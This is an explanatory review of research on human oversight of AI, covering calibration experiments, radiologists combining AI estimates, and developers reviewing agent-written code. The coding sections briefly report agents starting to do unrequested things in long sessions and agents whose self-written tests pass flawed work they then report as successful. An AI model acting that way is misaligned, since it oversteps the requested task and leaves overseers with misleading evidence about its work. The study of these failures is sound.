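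To see why, consider a simplified case where an AI is right 75% of the time, everyone knows this, and its errors are unrelated to the person's. When the two disagree, a person who wants to be right should follow whichever is more accurate, so their choice depends on how accurate they believe themselves to be.

| Accuracy alone | Accuracy the person believes they have | Choice when the AI disagrees | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
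|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | Follow the AI | 75% | +10 points |
| 65% | 85% | Keep own answer | 65% | 0 |
| 85% | 85% | Keep own answer | 85% | 0 |
| 85% | 65% | Follow the AI | 75% | −10 points |

The person who gains most in this example adds nothing to the AI's performance, because their final answers are the AI's answers. A large gain from AI can therefore come from deference alone.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds among professionals, using 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI. Martin, a co-author of the original experiment, measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experts. AI raised average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.09% to 90.61%. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those who scored one standard deviation higher on calibration gained 0.49 points more from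 AI. Among those with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less.

The result for calibration is fairly fragile. It weakened and lost statistical significance when Martin used a finer measure, which compares confidence with accuracy at each of ten confidence levels. The separate estimates for two of the dataset's three experimental designs were also not significant.

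Among overconfident people of equal accuracy, better calibration means lower confidence. The benefit of calibration might therefore come from lower confidence, which would help anyone whose AI is more accurate than they are. Martin replaced calibration with a measure of how far confidence exceeded accuracy. Radiologists with more excess confidence gained less, but this association was weaker than the one with calibration and not statistically significant. That slightly favours the idea that underconfidence does harm too, although the difference between the two results is small.

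Changing people's calibration is a better way to test whether calibration itself matters, and *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) did this in an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. After a treatment intended to calibrate their self-confidence, participants' final answers were more accurate than both the AI's answers and their own initial ones, while untreated participants didn't beat the AI. When treated participants disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. Their initial answers had also improved, however, so better reliance on the AI probably explains only part of their success.

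Knowing which answers are doubtful matters more to an overseer than knowing their own average accuracy. Someone who reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence doesn't help them decide which answers to hand over to someone else. An overseer needs confidence that is lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which is a form of the sensitivity described in the first section.

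Overseers also need to judge the work they produce with AI, and people who judge their unaided ability accurately may not judge this work as accurately. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their performance by about 4 points. Experience doesn't necessarily correct such errors. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them, and using it on just two tasks made their estimates worse. Although that study concerns effort rather than correctness, it suggests that calibration may not be a fixed trait.

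### Whether the skill carries over to other tasks

Riedl and Weidmann's data cover three subjects, more than most experiments do, but all three involve short questions with known answers. The second ability score appeared to be general across questions of this kind. Riedl and Rosas report that allowing each person's benefit from AI to vary with question difficulty did not improve predictions. To show that the skill is stable, the researchers would need to test the same people months later, or on a very different task such as supervising a programming agent.

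Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, came closer to that kind of work with 2,774 sessions in which professional developers used coding agents. A language model read the sessions, identified common behaviours and rated how strongly each user showed them. The researchers then fitted a model of the same family as the one above:

P(success) = σ(weighted sum of behaviour ratings − weighted sum of task properties)

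A high rating for giving the agent a narrow, clearly described job raises the developer's first sum, and a difficult task, such as deploying a complicated system, raises the second.

A developer's past success explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes in held-out sessions, and adding ten behaviours as predictors raised this to about 10%. Specific, limited instructions were associated with success. Supplying the agent with diagnostic evidence, or using evidence to confirm a failure, was associated with worse results. Developers probably collect evidence because something has already gone wrong, so checking is unlikely to have caused the failures. Adjusting for task difficulty doesn't fully remove this problem, and selecting overseers from such records could penalise the people who check most carefully.

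Ikram and colleagues conclude that these behaviours are not skills, because a skill should improve with practice and carry over to new settings. The developers' ratings stayed flat or fell slightly over successive sessions. The researchers also studied 171 students who used an AI tutor in two runs of a programming course. They used the behaviours that mattered in one run to predict exam results in the other, and three of the four predictions were worse than predictions from earlier marks alone. Exams measure what students learned rather than how well they worked with AI, so this is only indirect evidence about oversight. The ratings were also unreliable, since the language model's scores agreed only weakly with those of two human raters. The method could therefore have missed a stable skill.

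The setting can change a person's assisted performance too. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studied workers who received advice from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Working alone, none of them was more accurate than the AI, but some were when they had its help. When the workers' reliance on AI was visible, the number who were more accurate than the AI fell by about a quarter. So a test taken in private might overestimate how well someone will do when a manager is watching.

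### Using AI well and catching its mistakes

Most of these experiments reward a correct final answer, which a person can reach by asking good questions, copying a good AI or correcting a bad one. Only correcting the AI is oversight in the narrow sense. Riedl and Weidmann's data come closest to isolating it on questions the AI could not solve alone. Riedl and Rosas report that people still improved on these questions by 0.80. If this is on the usual log-odds scale, it would raise a 50% chance of success to about 69%. People who gained more on the questions the AI could solve also tended to gain more on those it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96).

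This is some evidence that one skill supports both productive use and correction, since people did not just copy answers the AI already had. But an AI that fails a question on its own may solve it when a person phrases it better or breaks it into steps, so some of the improvement could come from prompting. A second attempt may also help by itself. The final score doesn't measure how often people noticed a wrong answer but couldn't correct it. Noticing the error would still be useful if they could refer it to an expert.

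*AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* (2026) suggests that AI can make people worse at detecting errors even when their overall results are no worse. It compared teams that tried to reproduce published findings. AI assistance gave no measurable advantage, and teams with it detected fewer major errors than teams without it. Counting only the findings each team reproduced would not have shown this difference.

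The experiments also give little evidence on whether to choose an expert or a skilled generalist. Caplin and colleagues used members of the public, on a task that has no obvious experts. Martin's participants were all radiologists, so their results can't show how a well-calibrated person without medical training would have done. Riedl and Weidmann came closer by comparing people with more and less ability at the questions, but a talent for exam questions is not the same as years of practice in a field. A direct test would measure skill with AI on one set of tasks, then ask experts and non-experts with high and low scores to supervise the same agent on another set containing seeded errors (mistakes planted on purpose), and compare which errors each group catches.

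## Radiologists reading images with AI advice

Researchers can look more closely at how experts use AI advice in radiology. An AI that reads X-rays usually gives a probability for each finding, so researchers can measure how far a radiologist's own estimate moves towards it. The radiologists have also had years of training in the task, unlike the participants in most of the laboratory experiments, who were members of the public.

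### An accurate AI that didn't help on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each reading, the researchers showed the radiologist the X-ray alone, with an AI's estimates, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image, so the history contained information that the AI lacked.

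Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists estimated the probability of each finding for each patient. The researchers counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI separated patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did, so most radiologists would have agreed more closely with the panel if they had copied the AI's estimates. Seeing those estimates shrank the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not significantly reduce the radiologists' average error. Seeing the clinical history reduced that error by 4%.

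Distrust doesn't seem to explain this. The radiologists had first studied 50 examples of the AI's output, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it was inaccurate. The gains and losses from AI advice roughly cancelled out on average. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who were unsure did better with the advice, while those already confident that a finding was absent did worse. People who weigh new information correctly should not do worse on average with it, since they could ignore it. The radiologists must have been combining the AI's estimates with their own incorrectly.

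### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. It is easiest to state in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 80% is odds of 4. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the new evidence. For an AI estimate, strength means how many times more often that estimate occurs in patients who have the finding than in patients who don't. In logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers added two weights:

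log(odds with AI) = b · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d · log(odds without AI)

A perfect reasoner has b = d = 1 and calculates the strength of the AI's evidence after allowing for what they have already seen in the image. The best-fitting version for the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. They showed automation neglect, since evidence from the AI that should have multiplied their odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8.

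Automation neglect alone can't explain why AI advice sometimes did harm. A radiologist who adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer than without the adjustment. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image.

An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. Some of the X-rays show a shadow, and the AI's estimates are accurate on average.

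| What the X-ray shows | AI's estimate | Patients with the disease | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 71% | 50 | 20 |
| Shadow | 23% | 30 | 100 |
| No shadow | 2.5% | 20 | 780 |

A radiologist who sees a shadow starts with a 40% estimate of disease, because 80 of the 200 patients with a shadow have the disease. The AI's estimate is 23%. The radiologist's estimate should now also be 23%, because 30 of the 130 patients with both a shadow and this AI estimate have the disease. The AI's estimate already reflects the shadow, along with other details in the image that make the disease less likely.

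A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence counts the shadow twice and raises the probability of disease when they should lower it. An estimate of 23% occurs in 30% of patients with the disease and 11% of those without it, which is 2.7 times as often, so it seems to support the diagnosis. Multiplying the original odds of 0.67 by 2.7 gives 1.8, or a probability of 64%. If the radiologist also gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.26, the probability is about 46%. Automation neglect makes the error smaller here, so telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make cases like this worse unless they also learn to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own.

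In 22.5% of the experiment's readings, a radiologist who ignored the overlap would have moved their assessment in the wrong direction, and AI advice increased error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25%, they would have moved it in the right direction without going too far, and the advice reduced error by 0.095. In the rest, they would have moved it in the right direction but further than the evidence justified, and error rose by 0.032. Weighted by how common they are, these effects nearly cancel, which fits the lack of improvement on average.

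The equation describes how the radiologists' answers changed, but their actual reasoning may have been quite different. Agarwal and colleagues also did not register this part of the analysis in advance. They tested one alternative explanation, that radiologists raise their estimates in response to AI but are reluctant to lower them, perhaps because they fear liability for a missed disease. That doesn't fit, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

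### Dividing the cases between radiologists and AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital might do better by assigning each case to either a radiologist or the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to assign cases based on the AI's estimate, accounting for diagnostic errors and about $10 of a radiologist's time per patient. The best assignment depends on the cost of missing a disease.

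For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should handle about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's estimate. If radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence perfectly, however, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone even at $10,000 per miss, and radiologists would read the rest with its help.

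This supports separating the work only for radiologists who behave like those in the experiment, who received no feedback on their answers. Better training could change the recommendation. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, but an ordinary chest X-ray may show a dozen. A radiologist may still have to look at the image after the AI has decided one finding, which would reduce the savings.

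Other studies have found larger benefits from AI advice. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. AI raised the share of cancers they detected from 67% to 79%, and the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared from 82% to 87%. There were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the wider review. Strong evidence also comes from clinical practice, in a Swedish trial reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Agarwal and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a competent expert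 with an accurate AI can do no better than the expert alone, but not that this is a general rule in radiology.

### Which radiologists gained

Yu and colleagues studied how much 140 radiologists from this experiment gained from AI. After the researchers adjusted for chance variation, average error fell by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale for the half who gained more and rose by 0.36 for the other half. The researchers could not predict who would gain more, even by combining years of experience, specialism in chest radiology and past use of AI tools. Those they expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those they expected to gain more improved by 0.07.

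Only one of these measures, past use of AI tools, concerned process skill, and it was a yes-or-no survey answer. A radiologist who has used an AI tool for years may never have learned when it fails. So the result is good evidence against selecting people by their past use of AI, but weak evidence about skill with AI.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one, can make a careless analysis show weaker radiologists gaining more from AI advice. Suppose the AI has no effect and two radiologists each have a long-run average error of 10 points. On one set of cases read without AI, bad luck raises the first radiologist's error to 12 and good luck lowers the second's to 8. When they read with AI, both errors will probably be close to 10 again, so the first radiologist appears to gain 2 points and the second to lose 2. The AI then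 appears to help weak radiologists and harm strong ones, although the two are equally good.

Yu and colleagues needed separate cases to measure radiologists' unassisted error and their gain from AI advice. When they used the same cases for both, each extra point of unassisted error seemed to bring 0.36 points of gain, but the separate cases did not confirm this pattern. The false pattern arises because the same unlucky score counts twice, as evidence of low ability and as the starting point for measuring the gain.

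Ability may still make some difference to how much radiologists gain from AI advice. Among all 227, Martin found that the less accurate ones tended to gain slightly more, but this narrowly missed statistical significance until he accounted for calibration. Calibration by itself was unrelated to gain. Martin did find a link between the two among radiologists of similar accuracy, but it was not significant in a subsample of 140. A hospital could not use either measure alone to pick out the radiologists who would gain most.

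Ability was a much better guide to assisted performance. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were more accurate alone were still more accurate with AI. The average assisted error was about 8 points in the group with the lowest unassisted error and 15 in the group with the highest. In centaur chess, by contrast, unaided playing strength hardly predicted results. One reason may be that the radiologists adjusted their answers only slightly towards the AI's. If they had all copied it, they would all have been equally accurate. The better radiologists' continued lead therefore doesn't show that they used the AI more skilfully.

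### When the advice is wrong

The value of expertise is easier to see when the AI makes a serious mistake. Yu and colleagues found that when the AI's estimate was wrong by more than 80 points, seeing it increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points. In several other experiments, researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, or chose cases the AI had got wrong, and compared doctors with different amounts of experience.

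*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without a real AI that looks for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. The AI gave a false alarm on half of the scans.

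In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) asked 20 trainee radiologists to recommend what to do for 15 fictional patients. The trainees read descriptions of breast scans, not the scans themselves, along with AI cancer-risk estimates that were sometimes deliberately wrong. The advanced trainees had all completed a rotation in breast imaging.

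| Study and outcome | Least experienced | Intermediate | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: correct ratings when the advice was right, then when it was wrong | 79.7%, 19.8% | 81.3%, 24.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: sites of false alarms rated as clearly normal without AI, then with AI | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: correct recommendations when the advice was right, then when it was wrong | 77%, 45% | – | 91%, 89% |

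Experience gave some protection against wrong advice in all three studies, but how much varied a lot. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the advice was wrong. Each radiologist received right and wrong advice on different mammograms, so accuracy may have dropped with wrong advice partly because those mammograms were harder to read. The difference between experience levels is still informative, because all three groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right.

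The aneurysm study had only three readers at each level, so the identical figures for the most experienced group don't prove that such readers are immune to AI errors. The least experienced readers also benefited most from the AI, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their benefit would look smaller in ordinary practice, where about 2% of people have an aneurysm. Kim and colleagues estimate that only about one in nine AI alarms would be real at that rate. In the experiment, false alarms led the inexperienced readers to recommend 21 follow-up MRI scans, compared with 9 when they read the same sites without AI.

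Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also asked the trainees to rate their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Among advanced trainees, the median fell from 5 for right estimates to 1 for wrong ones. Among early trainees, it fell only from 4 to 3. The model in the first section linked noticing errors mainly to process skill, but here knowledge of breast imaging seems to have exposed them. However, the errors were large, at 33 to 80 percentage points, and experts may have less of an advantage with errors small enough to be plausible.

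Errors of omission may be harder to resist than false alarms because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. In July 2026, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported on a study that tracked the eyes of readers searching mammograms for breast cancer. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which left them less chance to use their knowledge of what a cancer looks like. The test set had 60 mammograms, and the AI missed the cancer in 14 of them (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

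Even an expert who recognises a false alarm may not act on that judgement. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI alarm even if they doubted it. An experiment that measures only what experts believe could overstate how well they would oversee the system at work.

### Experts who reject good advice

Endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, made the opposite mistake in a study by Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. In it, 22 endoscopists assessed 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Based on the study's counts, the endoscopists were right in about 69% of decisions without AI and 74% with it, while the AI was right in 85%.

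The endoscopists reached the wrong diagnosis despite correct advice in 16% of all decisions, and in another 5% they were right and the AI was wrong. Copying the AI every time would therefore have raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust would have made about 16% more cases correct, but that estimate leaves out the 5% in which the AI was wrong and the endoscopists were right.

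Roser and colleagues also report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one despite correct advice. But this finding rests on five decisions by four experts. Distrust of AI would also be an odd explanation, since the AI agreed with the answer the expert abandoned. In some cases, the expert may simply have had second thoughts after watching a difficult video again.

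The more informative cases are those in which the endoscopist was wrong without AI and the AI was right. Experts corrected 16 of their 57 errors (28%), and non-experts corrected 70 of 183 (38%). This difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that experts are worse at accepting good advice. Both groups left most of their errors uncorrected even with the right answer on the screen. In interviews, the endoscopists often could say only that the advice "did not feel right".

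Expertise also offered no visible protection against bad advice in this study. When the AI was wrong and an endoscopist had been right without it, experts switched to the wrong answer in 5 of 18 cases (about 28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (about 29%). These numbers are very small. The non-experts also averaged ten years in clinical practice, so they were far from novices, unlike the least experienced readers in the aneurysm study.

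These studies suggest that expertise partly protects against bad advice but doesn't ensure good use of sound advice. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists did much better than inexperienced ones when the advice was wrong. When it was right, they did only about 3 percentage points better and still gave the wrong rating 18% of the time. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, they would have rated roughly 71% of the mammograms correctly overall, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion.

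Rejecting bad AI advice and accepting good advice require different knowledge. To reject bad advice, a radiologist needs to recognise that it doesn't fit the image, which they learn from years of looking at images. To accept good advice that contradicts their own reading, they need to know when their reading is less reliable than the AI's. Experience teaches them this only if they find out afterwards which reading was right.

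Some experts may seem to resist bad advice because they hold to their own opinion whatever the AI suggests. In the terms of the first section, they may have a stricter criterion for accepting advice without being more sensitive to its quality. In the aneurysm study, false alarms didn't sway the very experienced readers, but their detection rate also barely rose, from 94% to 97% of aneurysms, though the high starting rate left little room to improve. The confidence ratings in the trainee study are better evidence of real sensitivity, because the advanced trainees were more confident than the early ones in right estimates and less confident in wrong ones. An employer who tests overseers only with seeded errors could choose people who are merely stubborn. A fair test also needs cases in which the AI is right and the person is likely to be wrong.

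### From a score to an agent's work

In most of these studies, the AI answers a fixed question with a score or a mark on an image. The radiologist can't question it, give it better instructions or ask it to try again, so the only process skill they can use is deciding how much to rely on it. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence on whether skill at steering an agent can make up for limited domain expertise.

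A radiologist also has the original image and can read it before looking at the AI's answer, while an agent's overseer often depends on the agent for the evidence. If a programming agent misunderstands a request and writes both the program and its tests, the tests will pass and the agent will report success. An overseer who treats the report and the tests as two independent signs of quality makes the same mistake as the radiologist who counts the shadow twice. A second model is a better check, but if it learned from similar data or reads only the first agent's summary, its agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

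Work is harder to divide between a person and an AI agent than between a radiologist and an AI that reads images. A hospital can use an AI's score to send uncertain X-rays to a radiologist, but an agent seldom gives a reliable probability of error for each step. Its steps also depend on one another, so a person who takes over halfway may build on an early mistake without noticing it.

The closest medical evidence comes from open-ended diagnosis, in which doctors must work out what could be wrong with a patient and what to do next. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI help with such reasoning. It used written cases and GPT-4, which newer models have since far surpassed. Doctors with access to GPT-4 could ask it anything they liked but gained almost nothing, scoring 76% compared with 74% for doctors without access. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

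## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programmers probably supervise agents more than any other profession does. Between late 2025 and early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public API, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Programmers can question an agent, redirect it and test its work, whereas most of the radiologists in the last section could only accept or reject a score. Process skill can therefore make more of a difference in programming.

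### From single lines to whole changes

Early AI coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion. An agent given a request such as "let customers pay by bank transfer" may change many files and submit them as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone reviews before they become part of the shared program.

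The reviewer can read the agent's plan before it starts. Afterwards, they can read the diff, which shows every line the agent added or removed. They can run the tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results for known inputs. They can also try the program themselves.

Each of these checks can miss problems. A plan takes only minutes to read, but the agent may depart from it. The diff shows every change, but not how the changes affect code that the agent left alone. Tests take almost no effort to run, but they cover only the cases that their author thought of, and the author is often the agent. Trying the program shows what it does, but only in the situations the reviewer tries.

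### How experienced developers supervise agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described their own habits, and nobody checked the code they had approved, so the study shows how skilled users oversee agents but not how many errors they miss.

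The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. Some listed things the agent must never delete or kept a file of standing instructions about the project, while others used the default settings. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the task into pieces small enough to test separately. One had learned to do this after an agent with too much freedom made an important technical decision in one part of the project and, hours later, a conflicting one in another.

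The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers had little need to, because the tasks were small and finished quickly. One developer also found that giving an agent new instructions midway didn't bring it back on track, and that it was better to stop, rewrite the request and start again.

Knowledge of the codebase mattered most when an agent changed an old program with many connected parts. One developer read and approved every line of these changes, because colleagues relied on that developer to know exactly how the code behaved. Developers gave agents much more freedom on prototypes, where a mistake would affect little else.

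Knowledge of the agent mattered too. One developer had a sense of what the agent got wrong and what it almost always got right, and used this to decide how much guidance to give. Another had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour in one session, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. This resembles Stephen's knowledge of his chess engines.

When reviewing finished work, the developers often took shortcuts. They treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and they skimmed the output for anything odd. When they lacked the knowledge to judge the work, they tended to trust the agent. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

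Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since a developer who carefully reads everything an agent produces may lose much of the time the agent saved. But the Go example shows that developers with experience of agents, and even years of programming, still need to know about the particular thing they are reviewing. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, although both agents may make the same mistake.

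### A change that passes its tests

Passing tests can mislead a reviewer. In an invented example, a coffee subscription company has a program that sends a delivery firm a file of all active subscriptions every night. The file has become very large, so a manager asks an agent to make it smaller. The agent changes the program to list only the subscriptions that changed that day. It also writes tests, which all pass. They check that a new address appears in the file, that an unchanged subscription doesn't, and that the format is right.

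However, the delivery firm's software treats any customer missing from the file as cancelled, so most subscribers get no coffee the next morning. Two people at the company know about this rule from an incident years ago, but they never wrote it down.

A reviewer who knows the rule can reject the change after reading one sentence of the plan, which states that the file will leave out unchanged subscriptions. Without that knowledge, a reviewer will find nothing wrong, because the diff matches the plan, the program produces a correct-looking file, and one of the tests passes only if the file contains the mistake.

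The same change could contain other errors that are easier to find without knowing the company:

| Error | The agent's tests | A second model reading the diff | A person who knows the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program crashes on a night when nothing has changed | Reveal it if one of them tries such a night | Likely to notice | Likely to notice if they read closely |
| A change made exactly at midnight appears in neither night's file | Reveal it only if one of them tries midnight | Likely to notice, because this is a textbook mistake | May well miss it |
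| The delivery firm treats missing customers as cancelled | Pass | Unlikely to notice unless someone has written the rule down | Notices at once |

Unlike in the first section's model, domain expertise matters more here for noticing the error than for repairing it. A reviewer has to know the rule to notice the error, but almost anyone could then repair it by telling the agent to restore the full list.

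An overseer without this knowledge could still prevent the failure if they had the process skill to ask who uses the file. The agent can't see the delivery firm's software, so the overseer would have to get the answer from someone with domain expertise, either at the firm or a long-serving colleague. The overseer could then add a test that every active subscription appears in the file, which would catch the same mistake if an agent made it again.

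One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that nobody would need to look at the code if tests captured everything the designers wanted. Domain expertise would then be needed to write the tests instead of to read the code. Someone at the coffee company would still have to know about the delivery firm's rule and realise it was worth testing.

### What a second model catches

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested how well AI reviewers find these different kinds of errors. He planted one bug in each of several short functions and asked models to review the code five times. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run.

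The results were much less consistent for rules specific to one field. Zietsman swapped the reserve fuel requirements for jet and piston aircraft in one function. Three of the four models he tested missed the error every time, and Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule in all five of its runs. None of the four noticed a breach of a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, but all four caught an error in an electricity bill every time. A second model can therefore supply some domain knowledge, but an overseer without that knowledge can't easily tell when the model has failed to supply it.

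In an early run, Zietsman accidentally left descriptions of the correct rules in the code. The model could compare the code with these descriptions, so he had to remove them to test the model on its own. The tests he wrote from the rules caught every bug, but he knew where the bugs were when he wrote them. The experiments were tiny, and he designed them to test his own argument that reviewers need a written specification.

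Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 real bugs that people had identified and fixed in public projects. They gave the reviewers the pull request that had introduced each bug. The best reviewer, which ran on Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments. A model released five months earlier identified 47.7%.

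Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1%. The human figure results from how the bugs were collected, so it doesn't measure skill. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the changes went in, and people found the rest later. The combined figure adds the bugs that the AI reviewer found among those the human reviewers had missed, which were 64.2% of that group. This shows that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that human reviewers miss, but not how many false alarms it would raise or how many bugs neither would find.

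The study provides better evidence about which bugs need knowledge of the system. The odds that an AI reviewer would find a bug were about 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 bugs from two large private codebases at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. Other possible causes include the absence of the private code from the models' training data and the far larger size of the codebases.

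Writing good instructions for the AI reviewer is a form of process skill that also helps find bugs. Instructions that encouraged the reviewer to explore more widely improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%. Using several agents together improved detection by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much.

A second model can also make sound work worse. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave two Claude models pull requests to repair, with comments from GitHub Copilot's general code review. These comments helped the models repair defects less than specific findings about the project's rules did. When a pull request had nothing wrong with it, the models still edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. In the first section's model, this lowers r, the chance that correct work stays correct, so someone still has to decide which comments to ignore.

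*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those made by people. The gap could mean that the AI's suggestions were worse, or that developers ignored good ones. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find a greater number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and didn't save them time.

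### Wording requests and writing secure code

Security flaws are hard for reviewers to catch because insecure code often works correctly in ordinary use. Suppose a program adds students' names to a database by pasting each name into a database command. It works for "Anna", so a simple test passes. But someone who types a fragment of a command instead of a name may be able to read or erase the whole database. A reviewer has to know about this attack, called SQL injection, to think of testing for it.

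In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on this problem. They randomly assigned 33 participants to work with an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and 14 to work without one. About 85% of the participants were students, and all could use the internet. The analysis covered five short tasks, including encrypting text, adding a student to a database and preventing access to files outside a permitted folder.

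Participants with the assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks, yet they were also more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant was weak by current standards, and the participants were a small group of mostly inexperienced users, so the results provide little evidence about how secure code from today's agents is. They do show that a person's confidence can rise while the quality of the work falls.

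Perry and colleagues also recorded how participants worded and revised their requests. Participants got more secure code when they spelled out the task, gave the assistant an outline of the function they wanted, or asked it to write small helper functions. Reusing the assistant's earlier output as a new request could repeat or magnify security problems. Participants who produced secure code with the assistant also added more context as they went and more often raised its "temperature", a setting that makes answers more varied.

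This fits the idea that process skill improves the result, but the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to write better requests. Participants who knew more about programming may have written both clearer requests and safer code. Outlining a function, for instance, requires knowing what it should take in and return. So the experiment can't show how much someone would gain from learning only the wording techniques.

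*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers. Each wrote part of a web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini, or with the paid version. The researchers gave a program one point for each of five kinds of security flaw it avoided, and they analysed the 138 programs that worked.

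Average scores were 1.8 without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, but these differences could be due to chance. Gemini seemed to help with some flaws much more than others. About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with Gemini. But about 95% of programs in every group let another website send requests in a logged-in user's name, although the researchers had asked everyone to pay attention to security.

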